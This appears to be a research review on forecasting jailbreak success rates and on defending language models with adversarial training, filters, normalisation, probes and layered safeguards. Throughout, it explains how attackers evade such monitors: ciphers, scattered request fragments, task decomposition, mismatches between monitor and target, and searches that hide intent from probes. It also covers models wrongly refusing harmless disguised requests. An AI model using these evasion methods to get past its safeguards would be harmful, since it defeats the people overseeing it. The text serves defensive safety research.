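The method relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the top scores follow one of a few standard patterns, including a straight line. If the best prompt in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time, the line predicts about 0.6% for the best in 10,000 and 2% for the best in 100,000.

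Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four models from Anthropic. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method that fitted all the probabilities instead of just the highest was too low in 72% of cases.

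A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts could still reveal a problem that the original sample had missed. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real answers and looked for a key term in each. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

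Many weak prompts can be effective together even if no single one is very effective, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

All the prompts for each substance came from one fixed generator, and the largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. The experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Such an attacker changes the distribution of prompts during the search, so a line fitted to the original prompts may no longer apply.

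### Requests that never succeed

Suppose a request has failed n times in a row. The largest per-attempt success probability p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that n straight failures show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/n.

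After 10,000 failures, p could therefore be as high as 0.03%. At that value, another 100,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But p could also be zero, and then no number of attempts would succeed. The rule applies to a request chosen before the test, not to one picked from a large set because it survived. If 400 requests all had a p of 0.03%, about 20 of them would survive 10,000 attempts by luck.

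This ambiguity affects every forecast. Ordinary Beta and log-normal distributions include no requests with a p of exactly zero, so they predict that success will eventually approach 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π, but π is difficult to estimate.

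In one hypothetical set of requests, p follows Beta(0.3, 3). A second set is identical except that the 9.4% of requests with p below one in 10,000 can never succeed.

| Attempts per request | Every request can succeed | 9.4% can never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | 91.5% | 89.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 97.9% | 90.6% |

In a set of 159 requests, the two descriptions differ by less than one request at 1,000 attempts and by less than three at 10,000. Chance variation in which requests were chosen would hide either difference. Both descriptions could therefore fit the results of an ordinary-sized test equally well, leaving it unclear whether a very persistent attacker would fail on 2% of requests or 9%.

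In Biroli's longest test on Qwen 7B, 43 of the 400 requests still had no answer that both graders considered harmful after 10,000 attempts. Under the barrier model, these requests have high barriers that the test was too short to overcome. Hughes and colleagues similarly wrote that their trends suggest the attack may eventually work on any request, but that this needs confirming at much larger N. Neither study could rule out that some requests had a p of exactly zero for the attack it used. Even for those requests, a different attack would have its own p, and the first attack's failures do not limit how high it could be.

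## Training the defence on transformed examples

A developer can try to make each attempt less likely to succeed by training the model, or the filters around it, on disguised requests. The choice of examples matters a lot because no training set can hold more than a tiny part of the 100 million variants that Timm and colleagues counted.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Let L(x, t) be the loss when request x arrives under transformation t. The correct output is the same for every t: refuse if x is harmful, answer if it is harmless. The developer can try to reduce either of two quantities:

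average loss = mean over x of [ mean over t of L(x, t) ]

worst-case loss = mean over x of [ maximum over t of L(x, t) ]

Training on randomly transformed examples reduces the average loss. Adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss, which is the loss on the most damaging transformation of each request.

A filter's average and worst-case error rates can differ greatly. If a filter misses one in every 10,000 variants of each harmful request, its average error rate on harmful requests is 0.01%, but its worst-case error rate is 100%.

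Adversarial training repeats four steps.

1. Take a batch of harmful and harmless requests, each labelled with the correct response.
2. For each request, search for the transformation that gives the current model the highest loss.
3. Update the model to reduce its loss on the transformed requests from step 2.
4. Start again with a new search, because the update has changed which transformations work best.

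Step 2 is the hard part because no developer can try 100 million variants of every training example. Worst-of-k sampling is a compromise in which the developer draws k random transformations of an example, computes the loss on each, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is ordinary random augmentation when k is 1, and it approaches a complete search as k grows.

### What random sampling misses

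If a developer trains on 100,000 randomly transformed examples, a weakness that affects one variant in 10,000 will appear about ten times. A weakness that affects one in a million has a 90% chance of never appearing, but an attacker with a pool of 100 million variants would still have 100 that work.

Even ten appearances in the training set may not be enough for the defence to learn to handle a transformation. Correcting all ten errors lowers the average error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. If the correction caused 11 new errors elsewhere in the training set, the average error rate would rise, so training to minimise it would tend to leave the weakness in place.

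Worst-of-10 sampling draws a million transformations over the same 100,000 updates. The more common weakness then appears about 100 times, and training will usually select it because its loss is high. The rarer weakness appears about once, which is unlikely to have much effect on the model.

An attacker who sends random variants has the same difficulty. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of hitting a one-in-a-million weakness is about 1%. But if the weakness depends on 20 yes-or-no choices, and each correct choice makes the model detectably less likely to refuse, the attacker can work them out one at a time, as with the simplest spam filters. Adversarial training therefore protects against such an attacker only if the search in step 2 is about as good as the attacker's.

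### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first compared these methods on images, where they could list every transformation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, trying all 775 combinations on a grid of angles and shifts. The table gives the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

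| Photographs | Training | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (CIFAR-10) | Standard | 93% | 61% | 3% |
| Small (CIFAR-10) | Random changes | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Small (CIFAR-10) | Worst of 10 | 91% | 92% | 69% |
| Large (ImageNet) | Standard | 76% | 63% | 31% |
| Large (ImageNet) | Random changes | 66% | 69% | 33% |
| Large (ImageNet) | Worst of 10 | 76% | 73% | 53% |

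On the small photographs, a random rotation or shift had almost no effect on the classifier after training on random changes, but an attacker who could try all 775 options still fooled it on 41% of images. On the large photographs, random training barely helped against that attacker and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy against the same attacker by about 20 points without that loss, though it took roughly six times as long.

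A poor search can also make a defence look better than it is. Engstrom and colleagues tried a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's angle and shift in whatever direction most increases the loss. Against the ImageNet classifier trained on random changes, it left accuracy at 66%, twice the true worst case of 33%. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift lowered accuracy more than this attack did.

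The classifiers also learned incidental details of the training data. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which a program can fill with black or with a reflection of the image. Accuracy dropped significantly when a classifier trained on one kind of filling was tested on the other, and training on a mixture of the two largely eliminated the drop.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested whether one classifier could resist several kinds of change at once. For each training image, they found the most damaging example of each kind, then trained either on all of these or only on the worst one. The two strategies gave similar results. On handwritten digits, a classifier trained only against faint noise spread over all the pixels was 91% accurate against that noise, and one trained only against rotations and shifts was 95% accurate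 against those. The best classifier trained on both kinds was 84% accurate when the attacker could choose the more damaging kind for each image. It could have reached 91% if learning to resist one kind had not made it worse at resisting the other.

A model trained on rotation and noise separately did much worse when the attacker mixed them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a smaller rotation with fainter noise, so that the two together used no more than the original budget. Accuracy fell from 84% to 63% on the digits, and from 66% to 56% on small photographs.

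They also proved that some conflicts are unavoidable, using an artificial task with one strong clue to the right label and many weak ones. A classifier has to rely on the strong clue to withstand a slight change to all the clues, but has to ignore it to withstand a large change to a single clue. No classifier can beat guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two kinds of attack.

This proof does not transfer to language models, because it depends on each attack destroying the information that protects against the other. A cipher and a role-play frame both leave the harmful request recoverable, so a model that understands the request could in principle refuse it in either form, without a forced trade-off between the two.

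The practical findings transfer better. A low error rate on random transformations is weak evidence of a low error rate on the worst one, and protection against two techniques separately may not extend to their combination. The computation needed for training is a more severe problem for language. Tramèr and Boneh found that it grew in proportion to the number of kinds of change, and they used at most three. Prompts also have no equivalent of the 775-point grid, so any "worst case" a developer reports is only the worst that the search found.

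### The training data of Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented example of training augmentation against jailbreaks is the set of filters Anthropic published in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. A model with no refusal training wrote requests on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed accidental refusals and transformed the remaining text by translating or paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt, applying known jailbreaks, and combining several of these methods.

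For their first version, they also had a model invent attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They left this material out of a later version that covered chemical weapons because many of the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they blurred the distinction the filter had to learn.

To test the later version, the team assembled jailbreaks from basic techniques and set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations missing from the training augmentation. The filtered model refused more than 95% of these held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. This is direct evidence that training on some transformations can protect against others, but it probably overstates how well the output filter handles unfamiliar transformations. The held-out transformations applied to the requests, so the answers may still have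 been familiar to the output filter. Sharma and colleagues add that these attacks were more likely to damage the model's answers, which may have made the answers look suspicious and therefore easier to catch.

The attempts were also fixed in advance, and the researchers set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak data as they could within the permitted false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that human attackers later got past filters of this design by scattering fragments of a request through a longer text or by having the model disguise its answer.

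One experiment isolated the effect of variety by changing the number of transformations used in training, with a quarter of the usual amount of data. The share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate generally rose with the number of transformations. The experiment doesn't show which transformations mattered or whether the benefit came from combining them.

Harmless training examples mattered at least as much as attack examples. Including synthetic text on permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%. A filter that recognises harmless requests more reliably can use a stricter threshold without exceeding the false-positive limit, so it catches more attacks.

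### Does the protection extend to unseen attacks?

Ordinary safety training does not reliably extend to disguised text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation had the highest success rate and worked on every model.

But some defences seem to need no disguised examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken; these heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. After training on harmful requests in plain wording only, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised this to 96.6%, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3%. The last version also rejected 3.0% of harmless requests, twice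 as many as the version trained on plain wording, so part of its advantage may come from rejecting more requests in general. The average rejection rate can also be high even if one family of attacks still often succeeds.

*Beyond Routine Compliance* gives a less encouraging result. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small reasoning models on 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks, then tested the models on jailbreak collections. In a second arm, they first trained each model on 72,000 trick questions, nearly all unrelated to safety. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and a careless reader forgets that the car has to be there. The table gives the share of answers that an automated grader labelled unsafe or controversial on one collection, WildJailbreak.

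| Model | Before training | Plain safety training | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 65% | 41% |

Plain safety training transferred weakly, and it did not transfer at all to one model. Training on trick questions, which gave models practice at looking past misleading wording, helped more, even though it taught nothing about ciphers or weapons. It lowered the rate by a further 12 points on average across three collections. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

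Protection can also be uneven across types of attack, so a developer who tests on only one benchmark may overestimate it. Wang and colleagues tested SInternal, a stronger existing method that trains a model to check whether answers are safe and then rewards it for safe behaviour. It lowered the WildJailbreak rate to about 2% on both Qwen3 models, but the rates were still 17% and 21% on a collection of conversations that build up over several turns.

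The same paper offers a theory of when protection should transfer. It treats a model's internal representation of a prompt as a sum of two parts, one for meaning and one for surface form. A new disguise changes the surface, and the theory limits how far this can move the representation:

D ≤ ρ × [ (cos α / κ) × √(E/μ) + L × sin α ]

Here D is the average movement, ρ is the size of the surface change, and E is the remaining error on the training task. The values κ and μ describe how much surface form and meaning varied in training, each measured in the direction where it varied least. L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training never included. The angle α measures how much of the surface change lies outside the training data. Better training reduces D when α is zero degrees, because the change then contains only kinds of variation seen in training, but it gives no guarantee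 about D at 90 degrees, where the change is entirely new.

A small unfamiliar part of a change can matter more than its size suggests. If training covers 90% of the change's squared size, sin α is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32, and at 99% it is still 0.1. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in their models and present the bound as a qualitative explanation. Still, the bound suggests that a developer should collect varied disguises, since another example of a familiar kind adds no new direction.

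Training on a wider variety of transformations can help a network handle new ones. *ALICE* (2025) trained a small network to solve substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10^26 such ciphers. The researchers varied the number of different ciphers in the training data while keeping the number of examples fixed. With 1,000 ciphers the network failed on new ones, but with 1,500 it solved them with high accuracy. Networks trained on fewer ciphers had lower training error, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have preferred the ones that had merely memorised their training data.

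Training on a tiny share of the possible transformations can therefore be enough if the model learns the rule that generates them. However, all these ciphers follow one rule, and the experiment measured whether the model could decipher text, not whether it refused requests. The experiment gives no reason to expect protection against a cipher that rearranges letters, or one hidden inside a role-play.

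Whether a model refuses an encoded request may depend partly on how well it can read the encoding. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, small detectors that look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity, on five uncommon ciphers. While the model could not read the ciphers, the probes scored only 57 to 67%, where 50% is chance. After the researchers taught the model to read each cipher by training it on encoded chat conversations, the probes recovered without being retrained. A defence based on the model's internal representation of a request may therefore not need retraining when the model learns to read a new cipher.

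Defenders can also disturb the model's internal activity directly during training instead of changing the text, which avoids the need to list transformations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that existing adversarial training tends to produce one narrow kind of harmful behaviour repeatedly. When they trained a model with disturbances that led to more varied behaviour, it resisted jailbreaks better.

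None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on new combinations of familiar techniques. Holding out a whole technique tests whether protection extends to new techniques. A developer could test combinations using Bugnot and colleagues' 132 ordered pairs of 12 techniques. They would train one filter on the 12 techniques separately and another on half of the pairs, with every technique represented, then attack both with the remaining pairs. If the second filter did much better, training on some combinations would have protected against others. If both failed, the developer would need to find the dangerous pairs and train on each of them.

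### The cost to legitimate users

A model can also reach a high refusal rate on disguised attacks by refusing every disguised request. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. They sent each request in plain text and again with its letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, inside a message explaining the encoding. The table shows how often each model refused.

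| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On disguised text, all four models would score about the same in a test that used only harmful requests. Llama refused 99% of these requests, but that doesn't show that it can recognise harm in disguised text, because it refused harmless requests just as often. It was reacting mostly to the explanatory message. When that message accompanied unaltered text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, while Qwen refused 12%.

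When Zhang and colleagues used bold mathematical letters instead, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Its blanket refusal of the earlier disguise therefore did not amount to general protection against altered characters.

Training can improve a model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in disguised text. Zhang's team tested Tülu 3 after three successive stages of its published training. In plain text, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points. In lookalike letters, the gap showed a similar gain, from 20 to 46 points, but remained about 34 points smaller than in plain text. Over the same stages, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, so that measure alone would have made the model look no better or slightly worse.

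Standard measurements of false positives miss much of this harm. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used tests of whether models refuse harmless requests, contain no encoded text. Wang and colleagues found on XSTest that plain safety training raised wrongful refusals from 4–5% to 6–8%, and that adding the trick questions brought them to 8–9%. Those figures don't cover harmless requests in code or cipher.

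Refusal rates for overall traffic can similarly hide much higher rates for students and working chemists. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, tuned for robustness, would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, while the later chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues tested the later version on legitimate chemistry questions from two academic tests, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier set and 26% of the harder one.

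Some of the blocking is deliberate, because the input filter's instructions were to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. This rule covers ciphers that nobody has invented yet, so the training doesn't need to generalise to them. If one legitimate request in 2,000 involved teaching the model a cipher, a perfect implementation of the rule would block every one of those requests but add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. A developer should therefore report false positives separately for code, each language and encoded text.

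Training the model itself can also reduce its abilities. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain safety training lowered scores on HumanEval, a programming test, from 91% to 84% for Qwen3-4B and from 74% to 68% for Qwen3-8B. The average over five reasoning and programming tests fell by 0.9 to 1.7 points, so programming declined more than most other skills. Training a separate filter avoids this loss, and the developer can add a new transformation to the filter's data without retraining the main model.

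Unlike probes inside the model, a separate filter can lose coverage when a developer replaces the main model. If the new model can read more ciphers, the unchanged filter may be unable to read them and would then cover a smaller share of the usable variants. The developer has to test the filter again with the new model.

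## Checking meaning instead of form

A defender can avoid retraining a filter for every new disguise by undoing the disguise before the check, so that many versions of a request become one. The defender can also check something the disguise leaves unchanged, such as the model's answer.

### When a monitor and its target read differently

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Network intrusion detection systems monitor the traffic entering an organisation's network and raise an alarm when they detect an attack. The traffic travels in small packets, which can arrive out of order, overlap or go missing. The receiving computer reassembles them, and the detection system has to do the same to check the data that computer will process.

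*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) shows how attackers can exploit any difference between the monitor and the target. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the target discards. The target may then read ATTACK while the monitor reads ATXTACK, which matches nothing on its list of known attacks. In an evasion attack, the target accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor reads only ATTCK. A stricter monitor is less open to insertion but more open to evasion, so the monitor is safe only if it accepts exactly what the target accepts. All four commercial products that Ptacek and Newsham tested were vulnerable to both attacks.

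A filter weaker than the model it guards has the same flaw. If the model can read a cipher that the filter cannot, a request in that cipher gets through by evasion. Harmless padding works like an insertion if it affects the filter's verdict but the model ignores it.

Some of these differences are easier to remove than others. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that careful programming can fill the gaps in how a monitor implements the rules for sending packets, just as a developer can add a Base64 decoder to a filter. But operating systems resolve overlapping packets differently, and a monitor can't determine from the packets alone which version a particular target will keep. Two language models may likewise recover different text from the same garbled message.

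A monitor can try to follow every possible reading, but the number grows exponentially. In an example from Handley and colleagues, eight packets carry two versions of each of four letters, which gives 16 possible words. A filter that tried to undo every transform would have a similar problem. With the 17 transforms that Timm and colleagues listed, an input has 290 possible readings if the attacker applies up to two in sequence and 4,370 if the attacker applies up to three.

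Checking more readings can also cause more false alarms. If each reading had a separate 0.05% chance of a false flag, checking 290 of them would block 13.5% of legitimate inputs. The real figure would probably be much lower, because most wrong decodings produce gibberish.

### Turning many forms into one

Handley and colleagues proposed a normaliser, a device that rewrites ambiguous traffic before it reaches the monitor or the target. For example, if two conflicting versions of the same data arrive, the normaliser can replace the second with the first. The monitor's analysis then doesn't depend on which version the target would have used. Handley and colleagues identified more than 70 such rewrites for the internet's basic protocols.

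The target model has to receive the rewritten prompt too. If a developer decodes a request for the filter but sends the original to the model, the two may still interpret it differently. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes a method that removes invisible characters and Base64 text from prompts, then translates the rest into another language and back. The translation keeps the meaning but disrupts attacks that depend on exact wording.

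Rewriting can break legitimate uses. Every packet carries a limit on how many more network links it may cross, and a normaliser can raise a low limit so the packet reaches the target. This disables traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low limits. Similarly, someone who asks why a Base64 string won't decode needs the model to see the original string.

A normaliser also has to store incomplete data until the rest arrives, so an attacker can try to fill its memory. Because all traffic passes through it, a normaliser can fail closed, blocking whatever it cannot process. A monitor that only watches traffic fails open, so traffic continues without inspection. Sharma and colleagues' rule against teaching the model any cipher is a fail-closed approach.

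More fundamentally, normalisation can only undo changes of form. If a defender could reverse all 17 of Timm's transforms, the 6.1 billion combinations would shrink to about 340 million. The remaining combinations use devices such as personas and gaps in documents, which a decoder cannot remove because the text is already readable.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same limit in results from a 2024 contest. Attackers tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were protected by system instructions, a conventional text-filtering program and a language-model filter. Normalising the input would neutralise three of the four classes of successful attack: formatting requests as code, writing characters as numbers and splitting text into pieces. The fourth class worked through meaning, and no combination of filters blocked all four.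 In one successful attack, GPT-3.5 gave the secret as a list of character codes, so a defender may need to normalise answers as well as requests.

The taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts rephrasing in the same class as misspelling and character substitution, although paraphrases are harder to normalize. A program can map lookalike characters back to ordinary letters, but there is no standard wording to which it could reduce every paraphrase.

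### Checking the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer, so it can work without identifying how the attacker disguised the request. If the model answers in plain language, the answer is much the same whichever of the 6.1 billion combinations the attacker used. The attacker can ask for a disguised answer, but that instruction has to appear in the request, where an input filter can check for it.

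Constitutional Classifiers use such a pair of filters. The output filter is a streaming classifier. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the answer is finished.

A streaming filter may stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues tested the two filters on about 10,000 attacks. The filters blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the output filter stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared. In an earlier trial, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced the result to this error.

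The researchers also measured each filter's contribution on a sample of prompts from the human attackers. The model's own safety training lowered the attack success rate from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input filter cut it to 2%, and then adding the output filter cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model had a low rate, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters.

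The best-known results of the project come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | More than 3,000 estimated hours of human attacks | Automated attacks, fixed in advance |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of held-out attacks refused, against 14% without filters |
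| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Extra computation | More than the later version | 23.7% |

The prototype was far too strict to release, and the human attackers never tested the practical version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The improved method also did better than the prototype on the sampled attacks, but the attackers had written those prompts against the prototype.

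About 183 people actively took part in the human test, which offered bounties of up to $15,000, and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. None had fully detailed answers to more than five. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected on his blog that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The nine reports support that objection, although Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

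The most successful attackers mainly reworded the questions to sound innocent, or asked for very long answers, which earned points from the grader because of their length. Others broke a harmful task into parts that seemed harmless. Checking meaning helps little against this last method, because each exchange may be harmless on its own.

### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic later retested the two-filter design with thresholds lenient enough for a real product, and attackers broke it. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts. They count a vulnerability as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and attackers said these four took 27 hours to find on average.

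These attackers also made the answers worse by scattering the request or disguising the answer. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% for one and 49.0% for the other. This gap suggests attackers could find disguises that do less damage. Stronger models may also lose less accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues found for attacks that disguise the question.

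Anthropic replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then rereads it together with the answer as the model writes. This exposes harmless-sounding code names for dangerous chemicals and makes scattered fragments easier to recognise once the model starts combining them. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts on this design, roughly half the earlier rate. The new filter cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read the answers.

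To cut the cost, the researchers used a cascade, in which a cheap filter reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking an exchange costs one unit with the cheap filter and three with the expensive one, the average cost is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

instead of 3. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from the updated expensive filter alone.

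A cascade saves money at some risk, because it blocks an exchange only if both filters flag it. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently. Together they miss 1% if either one can block an exchange, but 19% in a cascade, where an attack has to get past only one of them. The first filter therefore has to catch nearly every attack. Developers can set it to flag exchanges on slight evidence, because a false alarm at this stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

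### Looking inside the model

In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations and converts it into a probability of harm. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

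A probe also avoids much of the mismatch between monitor and target, because it reads the model's internal representation of a disguised request and so needs no separate decoder. Handley and colleagues noted that a monitor running on the target computer has exact information about how that computer interprets its traffic. They did not pursue the idea because an organisation would have had to install and maintain a monitor on every machine, but a developer guarding one model does not have this problem.

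The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive filter. For these exchanges, the system based its decision on a weighted combination of the probe's and the filter's scores. At three units of compute per check, the filter used an average of about 0.165 units per exchange. This is about an eighth of the earlier 1.3, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

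| System | Relative cost of the filters | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

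The savings are clear, but there is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break. At the rate found for the two separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The guarded models, half of the questions and the bounty rules also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade in the third row.

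Probes can also fail badly against an attacker who knows about them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. In ordinary use, the probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of 100 prompts that an automated search had adjusted to get past it. On a second model, a similar probe blocked 49% of such prompts.

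Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a much stronger model throughout the answer, whereas the Vicuna probe read only one layer, and only on the prompt. The Vicuna test still shows that an attacker can sometimes change a model's internal activity to hide a harmful request from the probe while the model still follows it.

### How much does another layer add?

Developers combine filters so that one might catch what another misses. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of an attacker's variants, and any one of them can block a variant. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of variants get past all three.

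Now suppose that 5% of variants defeat all three layers for the same reason, perhaps because none of the layers can read a certain cipher. The joint miss rate cannot then fall below 5%. For each layer to miss 10% in total, it must also miss about 5.3% of the other variants. If those misses are independent, the joint rate for three layers is

5% + 95% × (5.26%)³ ≈ 5.01%

| Layers | Joint miss rate, independent | Joint miss rate, 5% shared weakness |
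|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.26% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| Four | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With the shared weakness, an attacker sending random variants needs an average of 20 attempts, instead of 1,000, to get past three layers. The third and fourth layers add almost no protection.

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relationship:

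joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ. In the example, two layers have a ρ of about 0.47.

Researchers have measured correlations of about this size between real filters. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, with 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

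A different kind of check helped more. A layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, more than the judge did, but the two together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When Yang counted referrals to a human reviewer as misses, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced this to two.

Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

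equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and four were worth 1.65. One judge plus the rules was worth about two.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer therefore needs to record which variants each layer misses, because the layers' individual miss rates don't show how much the misses overlap.

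These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because nobody was trying to get around them. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from a domain they did not target. An attacker who re-encodes a request can easily defeat a rule that looks for particular words. The two layers would then offer little more protection than the judge alone. Yang also warns that the lack of a detectable correlation in the data does not establish independence.

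Cunningham and colleagues also found, in attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers, that layers that worked in different ways complemented each other better than layers of the same kind. Their probe's scores correlated less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other, even though all of them were trained on essentially the same data. Combining the probe with a small filter also blocked more attacks than combining that filter with another of the same kind.

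Two layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers don't share a flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, ran a separate automated search against each one, and compared which of 100 harmful requests each search could get answered. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the search against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier than others, and this alone could explain much of the apparent overlap. These correlations also cannot be used in the formula for the joint miss rate, because it requires the same inputs for both layers and each safeguard faced different prompts.

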